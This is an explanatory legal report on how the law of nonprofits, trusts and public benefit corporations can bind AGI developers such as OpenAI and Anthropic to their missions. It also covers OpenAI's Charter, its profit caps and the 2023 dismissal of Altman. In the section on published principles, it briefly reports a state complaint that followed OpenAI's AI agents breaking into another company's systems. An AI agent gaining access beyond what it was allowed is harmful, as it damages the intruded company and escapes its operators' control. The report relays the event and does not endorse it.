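# Who should control artificial general intelligence: legal ways to hold a developer to the benefit of humanity

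## What the law can require of a company that promises to benefit humanity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the work people do with their minds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and some have said in writing that they will do it for the good of everyone. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on its governance, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company, which makes the Claude models, committed itself to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its certificate of incorporation, the document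 filed with a state to create a company.

If a company has AGI, its directors may have to choose between making a great deal of money and keeping the company's promise to benefit humanity. Whether the law can hold them to that promise depends on whom the promise binds, what it requires of them, who can sue to enforce it, and what a court can order. The answers depend much more on the company's legal form than on how generously it words its purpose.

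Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware and California. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. Both have their headquarters in California, whose attorney general supervises charities that operate there. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears disputes over how directors behave. Quillen and Hanrahan (1993) point out in *A Short History of the Court of Chancery* that the court's best-known corporate decisions rest on fiduciary duty, an idea borrowed from the old law of trusts. It requires someone who manages something for others to act with loyalty and care. The legal forms differ in whom, or what, directors must be loyal to.

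### Directors, stockholders and the business judgment rule

An ordinary business corporation is run for its stockholders. They elect the directors and can vote them out. They also own whatever remains after the company has met its contracts with employees, lenders and customers. A Delaware opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* concludes from this that directors must, within the law, make the stockholders' interest their goal, and that other groups count "only instrumentally". Directors may therefore spend money on safety or on the public if they think it will pay off for the company over the long run.

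Under the business judgment rule, a court reviewing a board's decision looks at how the directors reached it, and rarely at whether it turned out well. If the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake, the court lets the decision stand, even if it turned out badly. A stockholder who wants more scrutiny has to show that one of those conditions was not met.

Courts are likely to defer to an AI developer's board whether it holds back a dangerous model or releases it. The board can justify holding the model back by saying that an accident would ruin the company, and it can justify a release by pointing to the revenue. A judge is unlikely to question either reason. No one in an ordinary corporation has a right to insist on caution for humanity's sake, and a board that admitted to giving up stockholder value purely for the good of humanity would lose its best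 defence.

### The nonprofit corporation

A nonprofit corporation has directors and a certificate of incorporation, like other corporations, but nobody owns it. In Delaware, it has no stock and no membership interests, so no member has a claim on its profits. It is charitable if it is also exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3), the provision for charities. *Chancery addresses charitable nonstock corporations* (2012) sets out both definitions. California's equivalent is called a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which is a charity and should not be confused with the for-profit public benefit corporation described below. It may not pay out profits, and people on its payroll and their relatives may not make up a majority of its board.

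The directors of a corporation without stockholders owe their loyalty to the purpose in its certificate. The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a dispute over a family foundation that the state's Supreme Court decided in 1991. Fred Kirby, the last surviving voting member, had secretly made his wife and children members, and together they removed his siblings' side of the family from the board. The ousted directors sued. Delaware's attorney general joined the suit and also complained that Kirby had directed the foundation to vote its shares for his election to the boards of American Express and other companies.

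The court held that the business judgment rule, which bars judges from second-guessing the wisdom of a business's decisions, also protects the directors of a charity. But because a charity exists for a limited purpose, those who run it have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers, even if the directors deliberated carefully.

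That standard did little to help the plaintiffs, although it sounds strong. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that Kirby had acted deceitfully and had probably entrenched his family, but it found no proof of financial harm to the foundation's beneficiaries that would justify removing him. Because the case was about money and family control, the judges did not have to decide what counts as a palpable threat to a purpose as broad as the welfare of humanity. Two honest directors could disagree about whether a given AI model threatens that purpose or serves it.

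### The charitable trust

A trust separates control of property from the benefit of it. One person, the settlor, gives property to a trustee, who must use it for somebody else. In a private trust, the beneficiary is a particular person, such as a grandchild, who can take the trustee to court. Courts traditionally refused to uphold a trust without identifiable beneficiaries, because nobody could have enforced it, but they made an exception for charitable trusts.

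A charitable trust requires an intention to create one, some property to put in it, and a charitable purpose. A federal court in California listed these requirements in January 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, the suit that Elon Musk, an early donor, brought against OpenAI. To define a charitable purpose, the court used the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow. The advancement of knowledge qualifies, as does any other purpose that benefits the community enough. There is no fixed list, because a community's interests change with time and place. A trust for the poor is charitable, unlike one for three cousins of the person who created it. Humanity is a broader group still, so a trust meant to benefit all of it can also be charitable.

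Vagueness can matter earlier, when a court decides whether a gift created a trust. Under the Restatement, an outright gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital to support medical research does. The duty attaches to the donated property, so a nonprofit corporation can hold a particular donation in charitable trust, under a narrower obligation than its certificate imposes on its other assets.

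Trustees cannot drop a trust's purpose because it has become inconvenient. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) allows the purpose to be changed only through one of two statutory routes. Under the doctrine of *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court redirects a trust to a similar purpose when the original one has become unlawful or unworkable.

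### Who may sue for a charity

Humanity is a good object for a charity because it is so broad, but that breadth also prevents individual people from suing to enforce the charity's purpose. Standing, the right to bring a particular claim, normally goes to people with a stake of their own. Everyone has an interest in AGI turning out well, and nobody has a larger share in the charity's property than anyone else. Under the older California rule, which the state's Supreme Court recited in 1964 in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, only a trustee, a beneficiary or a person with a right to get the property back could object to how a charity used it. Judges also worried that if any member of the public could sue, charities would spend their money on lawyers.

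The state sues instead, through its attorney general. California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation. His authority extends to nonprofits formed elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) cites the statutes that give him this authority and applies them to OpenAI's nonprofit. This agreement with OpenAI, dated 27 October 2025, set the terms on which he would not oppose its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general has a similar role over Delaware nonprofits. Her review of the same restructuring took more than a year and ended in a formal statement of no objection, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

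An attorney general is an elected official with a small staff for this work and discretion over which cases to bring. The California Attorney General (2022) told the state's supreme court in a brief that he supervised well over 100,000 organisations. The court noted in *Holt* that an attorney general may never learn of wrongdoing inside a charity, or may not know the charity well enough to understand the wrongdoing's significance. OpenAI is too prominent to escape his notice altogether, but the court's point fully applies to its internal tests, because the people who first learn what a model did in them all work at the company.

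For this reason California gives insiders standing as well. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust: the corporation or a member in its name, an officer, a director, a person with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets, and the attorney general. Any of the others who sues must notify the attorney general, who may join the case. The attorney general can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue.

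Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, considered whether a board can get around that list by removing a director who has sued. Debra Turner, a director of a San Diego foundation, sued her four fellow directors over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. At the next board election the four nominated and seconded one another, nobody nominated her, and she lost her seat. Two lower courts dismissed her case because she was no longer a director. The supreme court reversed, and Guerrero wrote that a director only needs to hold office on the day she files, since otherwise the accused could end any lawsuit by getting rid of the person who brought it. If a nonprofit board splits over safety, a dissenter can therefore continue her suit after losing her seat, but she may be unable to sue if she resigns in protest first.

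Donors have a narrower right to sue. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, for failing to meet the written conditions on which the donor had endowed a chair in heart surgery. The court in *Musk v. Altman* relied on that case. The Restatement now lists the settlor (the person who creates a trust) among those who may enforce a charitable trust, together with anyone who has a "special interest" in it, and in January 2026 the federal court accepted that Musk had standing on both grounds. The extent of donor standing is contested, and it is unsettled how California's list of who may sue applies to a nonprofit that, like OpenAI's, is a Delaware corporation.

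Under section 5142, a court can forbid or correct a breach, award damages for it or remedy it in another way. Any money or property recovered goes back to the charitable purpose, not to the plaintiff. Under section 5223, a court can remove a director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and bar that person from re-election for a time. The attorney general or a fellow director can ask for this.

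Contracts with outsiders are harder to undo. Under the California Corporations Code, a court can cancel or block such a contract only if every party to it is before the court, the result is fair, and no party has paid value in good faith without knowing of the trust restriction. If a charity licenses its technology to a business partner in breach of its purpose, and the partner pays in good faith without knowing of the restriction, the licence stands. Any remedy then has to come from the directors and the proceeds of the licence.

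### The purpose trust

Under section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, a trust for any declared purpose that can be attained is valid, even if no identifiable person benefits from it. Backers can use such a trust when their purpose is not charitable, or when they would rather not submit to the rules for charities.

Somebody must still be able to enforce the trust, and the founders largely choose who. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* revised the section governing these trusts in August 2025, and the changes apply regardless of when a trust was created. The trust document appoints an "enforcer", and if no enforcer is willing or able to serve, the Court of Chancery appoints one. Unless the document rules it out, a person whose interest in the purpose is more than a "general public interest" may ask the court to install or remove an enforcer. The founders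 may also give one person exclusive standing. The section gives the attorney general no role.

So a purpose trust for the benefit of humanity is lawful, and its founders can bar the public from suing to enforce it. This can be reasonable, since it spares the trustees from frivolous suits and suits by competitors. But holding the trustees to the trust's purpose then depends entirely on the enforcer's independence. An enforcer is a fiduciary by default, but the trust document can change that. Where enforcers are serving, one of Delaware's two routes for modifying the trust requires the written consent or non-objection of each of them, again unless the document provides otherwise.

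The best-known purpose trust in AI is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors through a special class of shares, Class T. Under the trust document, as Morley and colleagues describe it, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a minimum amount of the company's equity for a minimum period.

### The public benefit corporation

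A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a social purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Delaware created the form on 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020). Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company that has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. The governing text, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, has only eight sections, numbered 361 to 368.

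Section 361 makes a public benefit corporation (PBC) subject to ordinary corporate law except where the special sections set different rules. Section 362 requires its certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit, which can be nearly any positive effect on people, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Section 364 requires a notice on the stock certificates so that investors know they have bought shares in a PBC.

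The directors' central duty, set out in section 365, is to run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The section does not assign weights or an order of priority. A board that wants to be careful therefore has more freedom than the board of an ordinary corporation, because it can turn down a profitable release for the public's sake and openly give that reason.

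The same section leaves outsiders with little legal recourse. A director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so naming humanity as a company's beneficiary gives no one a legal claim. A director meets the duty to stockholders if the decision was informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This is the business judgment rule written into the statute, and only an absurd decision would fail it. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Such a director will often owe no damages, because Delaware companies commonly protect their directors from damages for carelessness, and only disloyalty and bad faith fall outside that protection.

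Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company must publish the report only if its certificate or bylaws require it, but it can also do so voluntarily.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and section 367 requires them to own, together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a private PBC worth $500 billion with a single class of shares, the plaintiffs would need about $10 billion of stock. If the company then listed on an exchange, $2 million worth would be enough. A small investor who cares about the mission therefore has a much better chance of a hearing after the company lists, but can still only argue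 about a balance that the directors have wide freedom to strike.

The statute once made it harder for a company to stop being a PBC than to make other changes. An appendix to a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) covers when section 363 required a two-thirds vote. The current section 363 has no such requirement and only bans merging a nonprofit into a PBC. Under section 361, general corporate law therefore applies, so the board proposes an amendment to the certificate and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. A company that wants its promise to last longer has to require a higher vote in its own certificate or create a class of shares whose holder must consent. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has this kind of consent right through its Class N shares, which also let it appoint the company's directors.

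### Certificate, contract and published principles

A company can put the same sentence about humanity in three different places, with very different results.

A promise to benefit humanity limits what a company and its directors may do if it is written into the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Supreme Court treats the certificate as a kind of contract, and the Kirby case shows that it overrides the bylaws. While Kirby's opponents controlled the board, they passed a bylaw to replace his wife and children as members. The court struck it down because the certificate let the existing members choose the members. It distinguished an earlier case in which a similar rule appeared only in the bylaws, which the directors were free to change. Amending a purpose in the certificate of a public benefit corporation (PBC) requires both the board and the stockholders. In a Delaware nonprofit without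 voting members, the board can amend the purpose alone, with the attorney general as the outside check.

A contract binds its parties, and usually only they can enforce it. They can also agree to change it at any time. But a contract can be much more exact than a purpose clause, with dates, approval rights and a named court.

Published principles bind nobody on their own, because the company has made no bargain with its readers and can edit the page. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General includes all three kinds of text. The mission stays in the nonprofit's certificate. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the nonprofit's safety committee a right of approval over safety matters. The PBC also "will publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. A lawyer for the state could argue that this description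 is itself a representation about conduct. On the plain wording, though, the company undertook only to publish the Charter, which it could do without following it.

A company's published statements can also make it liable under the law against deception. Someone who gave money relying on a promise that the speaker never meant to keep may have a claim for fraud. A state can also act for the public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026 after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems, cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the Attorney General calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order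 changes and make it give up profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The claim does not depend on the company's legal form, so an ordinary corporation that made the same statements could face it too.

### One release under each form

Suppose a developer's mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, and its board is deciding whether to release a new model. The company's tests have convinced the directors that releasing it now will do the mission more harm than good. They also believe the release will bring in $10 billion. They read the reports before voting to release the model, none of them stands to gain personally, and the minutes record both beliefs.

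If the company is a nonprofit corporation, these directors have breached their duty. The business judgment rule protects directors who honestly believe a decision serves the corporation's purpose, and these directors believed the opposite. Their best defense, that the $10 billion will pay for good works later, fails because they took that into account and still expected net harm. The attorney general or a director who voted no can sue, and a court could forbid the release or remove directors. However, boards seldom record such expectations in their minutes. Without that record, the plaintiff has to use outside evidence to prove a palpable threat to the mission, while the directors all testify that they thought the release would help. Timing also matters, because a court can stop a release much more easily than it can recall a model that people have already copied.

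If the board holds the model, or the money that built it, on charitable trust, the directors are in the position of trustees who knowingly used trust property against its purpose. A donor who attached terms to the gift may then be able to sue, and the court can order the property or its proceeds back into the trust. How much the court can order back depends on what can be traced to the trust. A donor who paid for an early laboratory may struggle to show that a model built years later, mostly with other people's money, belongs to the trust.

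A purpose trust would more likely hold voting shares in the developer than run it. The directors' liability then depends on what kind of company the developer is, while the trustees owe the duties the trust creates. The trustees can replace the directors, and if they disregard the trust's purpose by failing to act, they are in breach of trust themselves. The enforcer can sue them in the Court of Chancery. If the enforcer does nothing, a member of the public cannot sue.

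In a PBC, the directors probably committed no breach, because they weighed the mission against $10 billion and their decision to take the money was informed and disinterested. A plaintiff would have to argue that no sensible person could have approved it, or that a board which expects net harm to its stated benefit has not balanced anything. The second argument is respectable, but only holders of at least 2% of the shares may make it, and in most companies those shareholders will share in the $10 billion.

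| Form | Are the directors in breach? | Who may sue | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | No | Nobody on humanity's behalf | Nothing |
| Nonprofit corporation | Yes, if a plaintiff can prove what they believed | Attorney general; fellow directors; in California also officers and members | Injunction; removal of directors; repayment to the charity |
| Charitable trust | Yes, as far as trust property went into the release | Attorney general; co-trustees; a donor who set terms; others with a special interest | Injunction; return of property or proceeds; removal of trustees |
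| Purpose trust holding the shares | Depends on the company's form; the trustees are in breach if they disregard the purpose | The enforcer, or whomever the trust document names | Orders to the trustees; a new trustee or enforcer |
| PBC | Probably not | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million worth if that is less and the company is listed | At most an injunction or declaration; damages are unlikely |

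The result in the last row would change if two of the PBC's directors had a bonus that depended on revenue from the release. Those directors would no longer be disinterested, so they would lose the protection of section 365 and have to defend the decision on its merits. Even a valuable shareholding would not normally have the same effect. Under the Delaware Code, a director's stock alone does not create a conflict over how the board balances profit against the mission unless it would have created one in an ordinary corporation.

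## OpenAI's Charter and capped-profit company, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI, Inc. became a Delaware nonprofit corporation on 8 December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, gives its specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". Under this clause, the resulting technology "will benefit the public", and OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The clause rules out private gain but does not mention AGI, safety or humanity.

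This clause would be hard to enforce against directors because its wording is loose. A lawyer could read "will benefit the public" as a prediction, and "when applicable" lets the board decide when to release its code. Another article is stricter. It dedicates the corporation's property "irrevocably" to these purposes and, if OpenAI closes, requires whatever remains after its debts are paid to go to another charity or to a government for public use. An attorney general could use that article against directors who handed assets to themselves, but it would help much less against directors who built something dangerous while sincerely believing that the public would benefit.

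Within the organisation, OpenAI's directors answered only to each other, because the bylaws made them the corporation's members, with the exclusive right to elect directors and to remove them with or without cause. Attorneys general were responsible for outside supervision, which started late in California. A charity must register there within thirty days of receiving assets. OpenAI received its first assets in January 2016, but the registry didn't receive OpenAI's registration form until late August 2017.

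When OpenAI applied for its federal tax exemption in 2016, it also told the tax authorities that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit entities or for any role in developing commercial products, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. A charity can change its plans if the new ones still serve its purpose. An OpenAI spokesperson later defended the change on roughly these grounds, saying that useful products, many of them free, were the best way to carry out the mission.

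In 2018, OpenAI stated in its Charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It added this mission to its certificate of incorporation through an amendment in April 2020. In 2025, legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees opposed the company's restructuring in Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which treats the amended wording as the charity's legal purpose.

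### The Charter's commitments

The Charter groups OpenAI's principles for carrying out its mission under four headings. Under the one on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter does not specify what counts as broad distribution. Free access to a chatbot might qualify, as might a cash payment to everyone on Earth. An attorney general could probably rely on this promise only in an extreme case, such as the directors selling sole control of an AGI to one buyer. Even then, the legal ground would be the purpose stated in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation rather than the Charter.

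The Charter's most legal-sounding sentence is under the same heading: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It adds little to the duty that a charity's directors already owe to its purpose, and it gives no member of the public a right to sue. The promise that follows, to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, is easier to apply because a judge can find out whether a director had money at stake in a vote. But the ordinary duty of loyalty already covers directors' conflicts, so the attorney general or a fellow director could sue over them without citing the Charter.

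On long-term safety, the Charter commits OpenAI to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and getting other developers to adopt it, but sets no budget or deadline. A specific figure might not have helped much. Not for Private Gain reports that OpenAI later promised 20% of its computing resources to the team responsible for AGI's safety and broke the promise. A claim over such a broken promise would most likely rest on the law against deception.

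The Charter's section on technical leadership, by contrast, gives a board a mission-based reason for nearly any decision to build faster. There, OpenAI states that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers quoted this passage to California's attorney general just before explaining why OpenAI had needed outside investors.

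Under the Charter's last heading, OpenAI promises to cooperate with research and policy institutions and to provide public goods. In 2018 that meant publishing most of its research, but OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication. It can therefore stop publishing without breaking the Charter. The 2015 certificate is a better basis for demanding open research. Musk later claimed that openness was part of a founding agreement.

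### The promise to stop and assist

The Charter's most unusual commitment, under the safety heading, is that OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

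Nearly every term here leaves room to avoid the promise. OpenAI does not define "value-aligned", and its own board would judge whether a rival qualified. The board could reject a competitor as too secretive, too close to an army or too eager for profit, and if no rival qualified, the promise would never apply. Not for Private Gain therefore urged the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI regards the other frontier companies as not mission-aligned, and why.

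The two-year test is only an example, and it depends on a forecast. Suppose OpenAI's directors give a careful rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and their own company a 70% chance. The rival has passed the suggested threshold, but the directors can say that it won't get there before OpenAI, so they may keep competing. The promise was meant to prevent this kind of close race. On this reading, only a developer that believes it is behind has to stop, and developers usually know much more about their own unreleased models than about anyone else's.

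It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to stop. At a minimum it would have to give up its own attempt at AGI. If "competing" includes selling products and recruiting researchers, it might have to give up much of its business too. Not for Private Gain suggests that OpenAI could assist by offering its computing power, talent and intellectual property to another American company or to the US government. OpenAI could license its code and model weights, subject to rights it had already granted to others, but its researchers could decline to work for the rival. OpenAI (2019) was a little more specific when it announced its for-profit company, and said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received less or nothing.

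The rival could not sue for this help, because it paid nothing for the promise and there is no agreement until both sides sign one. Both sides would also have to make sure that an agreement between leading developers to stop competing complied with antitrust law. A dissenting OpenAI director or an attorney general would have a better chance by suing to enforce the charity's purpose, but would have to prove that continuing to compete threatened it. A judge who agreed could forbid a training run, but an order for one laboratory to give another useful help for years would be much harder to supervise.

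OpenAI has not explained publicly how it would carry out the promise. Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI in September to confirm that the commitment still stands and to describe its preparations. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) omits the commitment. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because a company can collaborate on safety while continuing to compete. Altman did not say that his principles replace the Charter, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026.

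### Whether the Charter binds the directors

OpenAI introduced the Charter as "the strategy we've refined over the past two years", and a board that adopts a strategy can usually drop it. Even people who want OpenAI to honour the Charter accept that it does not bind the company by itself. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and that it isn't. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to define safe AGI and benefit to humanity in that certificate, because a filed commitment would be public and durable.

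The opposing argument starts from the duty that a charity's directors owe to its purpose. That duty depends on what "benefits all of humanity" requires. Not for Private Gain argues that the purpose is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it, and points out that under the Charter, OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this. On that view, directors who treat building AGI first as an end in itself misunderstand their duty.

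A court might consult the Charter when it interprets the certificate. Not for Private Gain explains that Delaware courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate and turn to outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, whereas California courts also consider evidence that supports a meaning the words could reasonably have. A phrase as broad as "benefits all of humanity" seems ambiguous enough for either approach. The board published the mission wording in the Charter before adopting it in the certificate, so the Charter is a natural place to look for what the directors meant. OpenAI's lawyers also treated the Charter as a source for the mission in 2025, when they introduced it "as stated in the Nonprofit's Charter".

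The Charter probably matters in court as evidence of what the directors thought their purpose required. If the minutes showed that they agreed a rival met every condition for assistance, but kept competing because they didn't want to lose the revenue, an attorney general would accuse them of knowingly acting against the charity's purpose and would use the Charter to prove it. If the minutes instead recorded an honest doubt about the rival's values, the business judgment rule would probably protect them. The two states that reviewed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring strengthened the case for using the Charter as evidence by having the new company publish it as its principles.

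### The capped-profit company

By 2019, OpenAI had decided that donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. Not for Private Gain puts the total raised from donors at $130.5 million, and OpenAI expected to spend billions. On 11 March that year, it announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that employed most of its staff, then about 100 people. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the returns.

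This arrangement gave the Charter some contractual force. OpenAI described advancing the Charter's aims as the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation", and every investor and employee had to accept in writing that this came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted its substance, which was that the duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, that the company might never make one, and that it could put all its cash back into research without owing investors anything. Microsoft invested one level down, in the operating company OpenAI LLC. Rose Chan Loui, a scholar of nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours that this company's operating agreement advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

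These terms protected the board from investors. If the directors had shelved a profitable model for safety, an investor who sued would have had to overcome a warning the investor had signed. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) noted that the operating agreement had altered the duties the company would otherwise have owed. But the terms did not let anyone outside OpenAI force the board to shelve a model. The nonprofit was the only party to these contracts with a duty to put the mission first. If it neglected that duty, the attorneys general could act against its directors, but not directly against the people running the business.

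OpenAI therefore tried to keep its board independent. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. In March 2019, the board had three employees (Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman) and five outsiders. One outsider was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors, a connection that a rule about directors' own stakes may not cover.

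The nonprofit was also meant to keep control of the most valuable technology. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could license its pre-AGI technology but did not have to, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission.

### What the cap was worth

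OpenAI also capped its investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the amount invested, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

The split after that depends on the size of the investor's share. If an investor put in *I* for a share *s* of the company's total payouts *V*, the investor gets the smaller of *sV* and 100*I*, and the nonprofit gets the rest of *sV*. The table uses a simplified case in which $10 million buys a 1% share and later investors do not dilute it.

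| Total paid out by the company | 1% share without a cap | Investor receives | Surplus for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $3 trillion | $30 billion | $1 billion | $29 billion |

The cap made no difference to this investor until the company had paid out $100 billion. With dilution, the threshold would be higher. The nonprofit's claim to the surplus was worth little if OpenAI became merely a very successful company, but an enormous amount if it built an AGI that took over much of the economy. The nonprofit also held its own capped stake, which Not for Private Gain puts at about 2%, based on 2023 press reports.

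thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes a more extreme calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth, Lovely arrived at a value of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. Microsoft would receive less than 1% of that, and the nonprofit would receive most of it. The total is speculative, because it depends on how much of AGI's value one company could capture. But the split shows how much money the cap could redirect if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders talked about.

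Microsoft's cap is uncertain. Chan Loui put it at 100 times its investment, but OpenAI had told Fortune in 2019 that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. Lovely's figure also fits a 100-times cap only if Microsoft had invested less than about $3.1 billion.

### How the cap changed

The well-known 100-times cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected later multiples to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. At nine times, an investor who put in $10 million could receive $90 million. But later investors put in much more, and $10 billion at nine times is $90 billion, as much as ninety of the first-round investors in the table could receive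 together.

The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. If the increases compound and apply to the first round, the $1 billion limit in the table would double in about four years and reach about $6.2 billion after ten increases and $38 billion after twenty. After twenty increases, an investor with a 1% share of a $3 trillion payout would keep the full $30 billion, and the nonprofit would get none of the $29 billion in the last row.

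Raising a cap takes value from a charity and gives it to investors. OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's charitable assets as mainly its capped stake and its right to the residual profits. Directors who gave up part of that right would need to show that the charity received something valuable in return, such as investment it could not otherwise have raised, and an attorney general could challenge a bad bargain. This made the cap easier to enforce than anything in the Charter, because a court can put a price on a share of profits.

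OpenAI kept most of the terms of its profit caps private, and it removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Altman's explanation that the caps had made sense when it looked as if there might be one dominant AGI effort. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain observed that OpenAI had still not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders could not work out how much the nonprofit had given up.

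## The nonprofit board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to rehire him, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The dismissal was the first serious test of the nonprofit's control over its capped-profit company.

The board had six members, including Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, who was also the company's president. The four who acted against them were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Directors could remove one another under OpenAI's original bylaws, so four votes were enough to take both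 men off the board. Because the nonprofit controlled the company, the same four could also replace its chief executive.

The directors did not have to prove to a court that Altman had done anything wrong. The business judgment rule would probably have protected their decision. The three independent directors were in a good position to rely on it, since OpenAI (2023) stated when it announced the dismissal that they held no equity.

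### The board's reasons

In their announcement, the directors gave one reason for dismissing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and so hindered its work. They offered no examples.

In a May 2024 interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023, two executives told the directors that they too could not trust him, and sent screenshots as evidence. Toner said that Altman could explain away any single incident, but after years of them the four directors no longer believed him.

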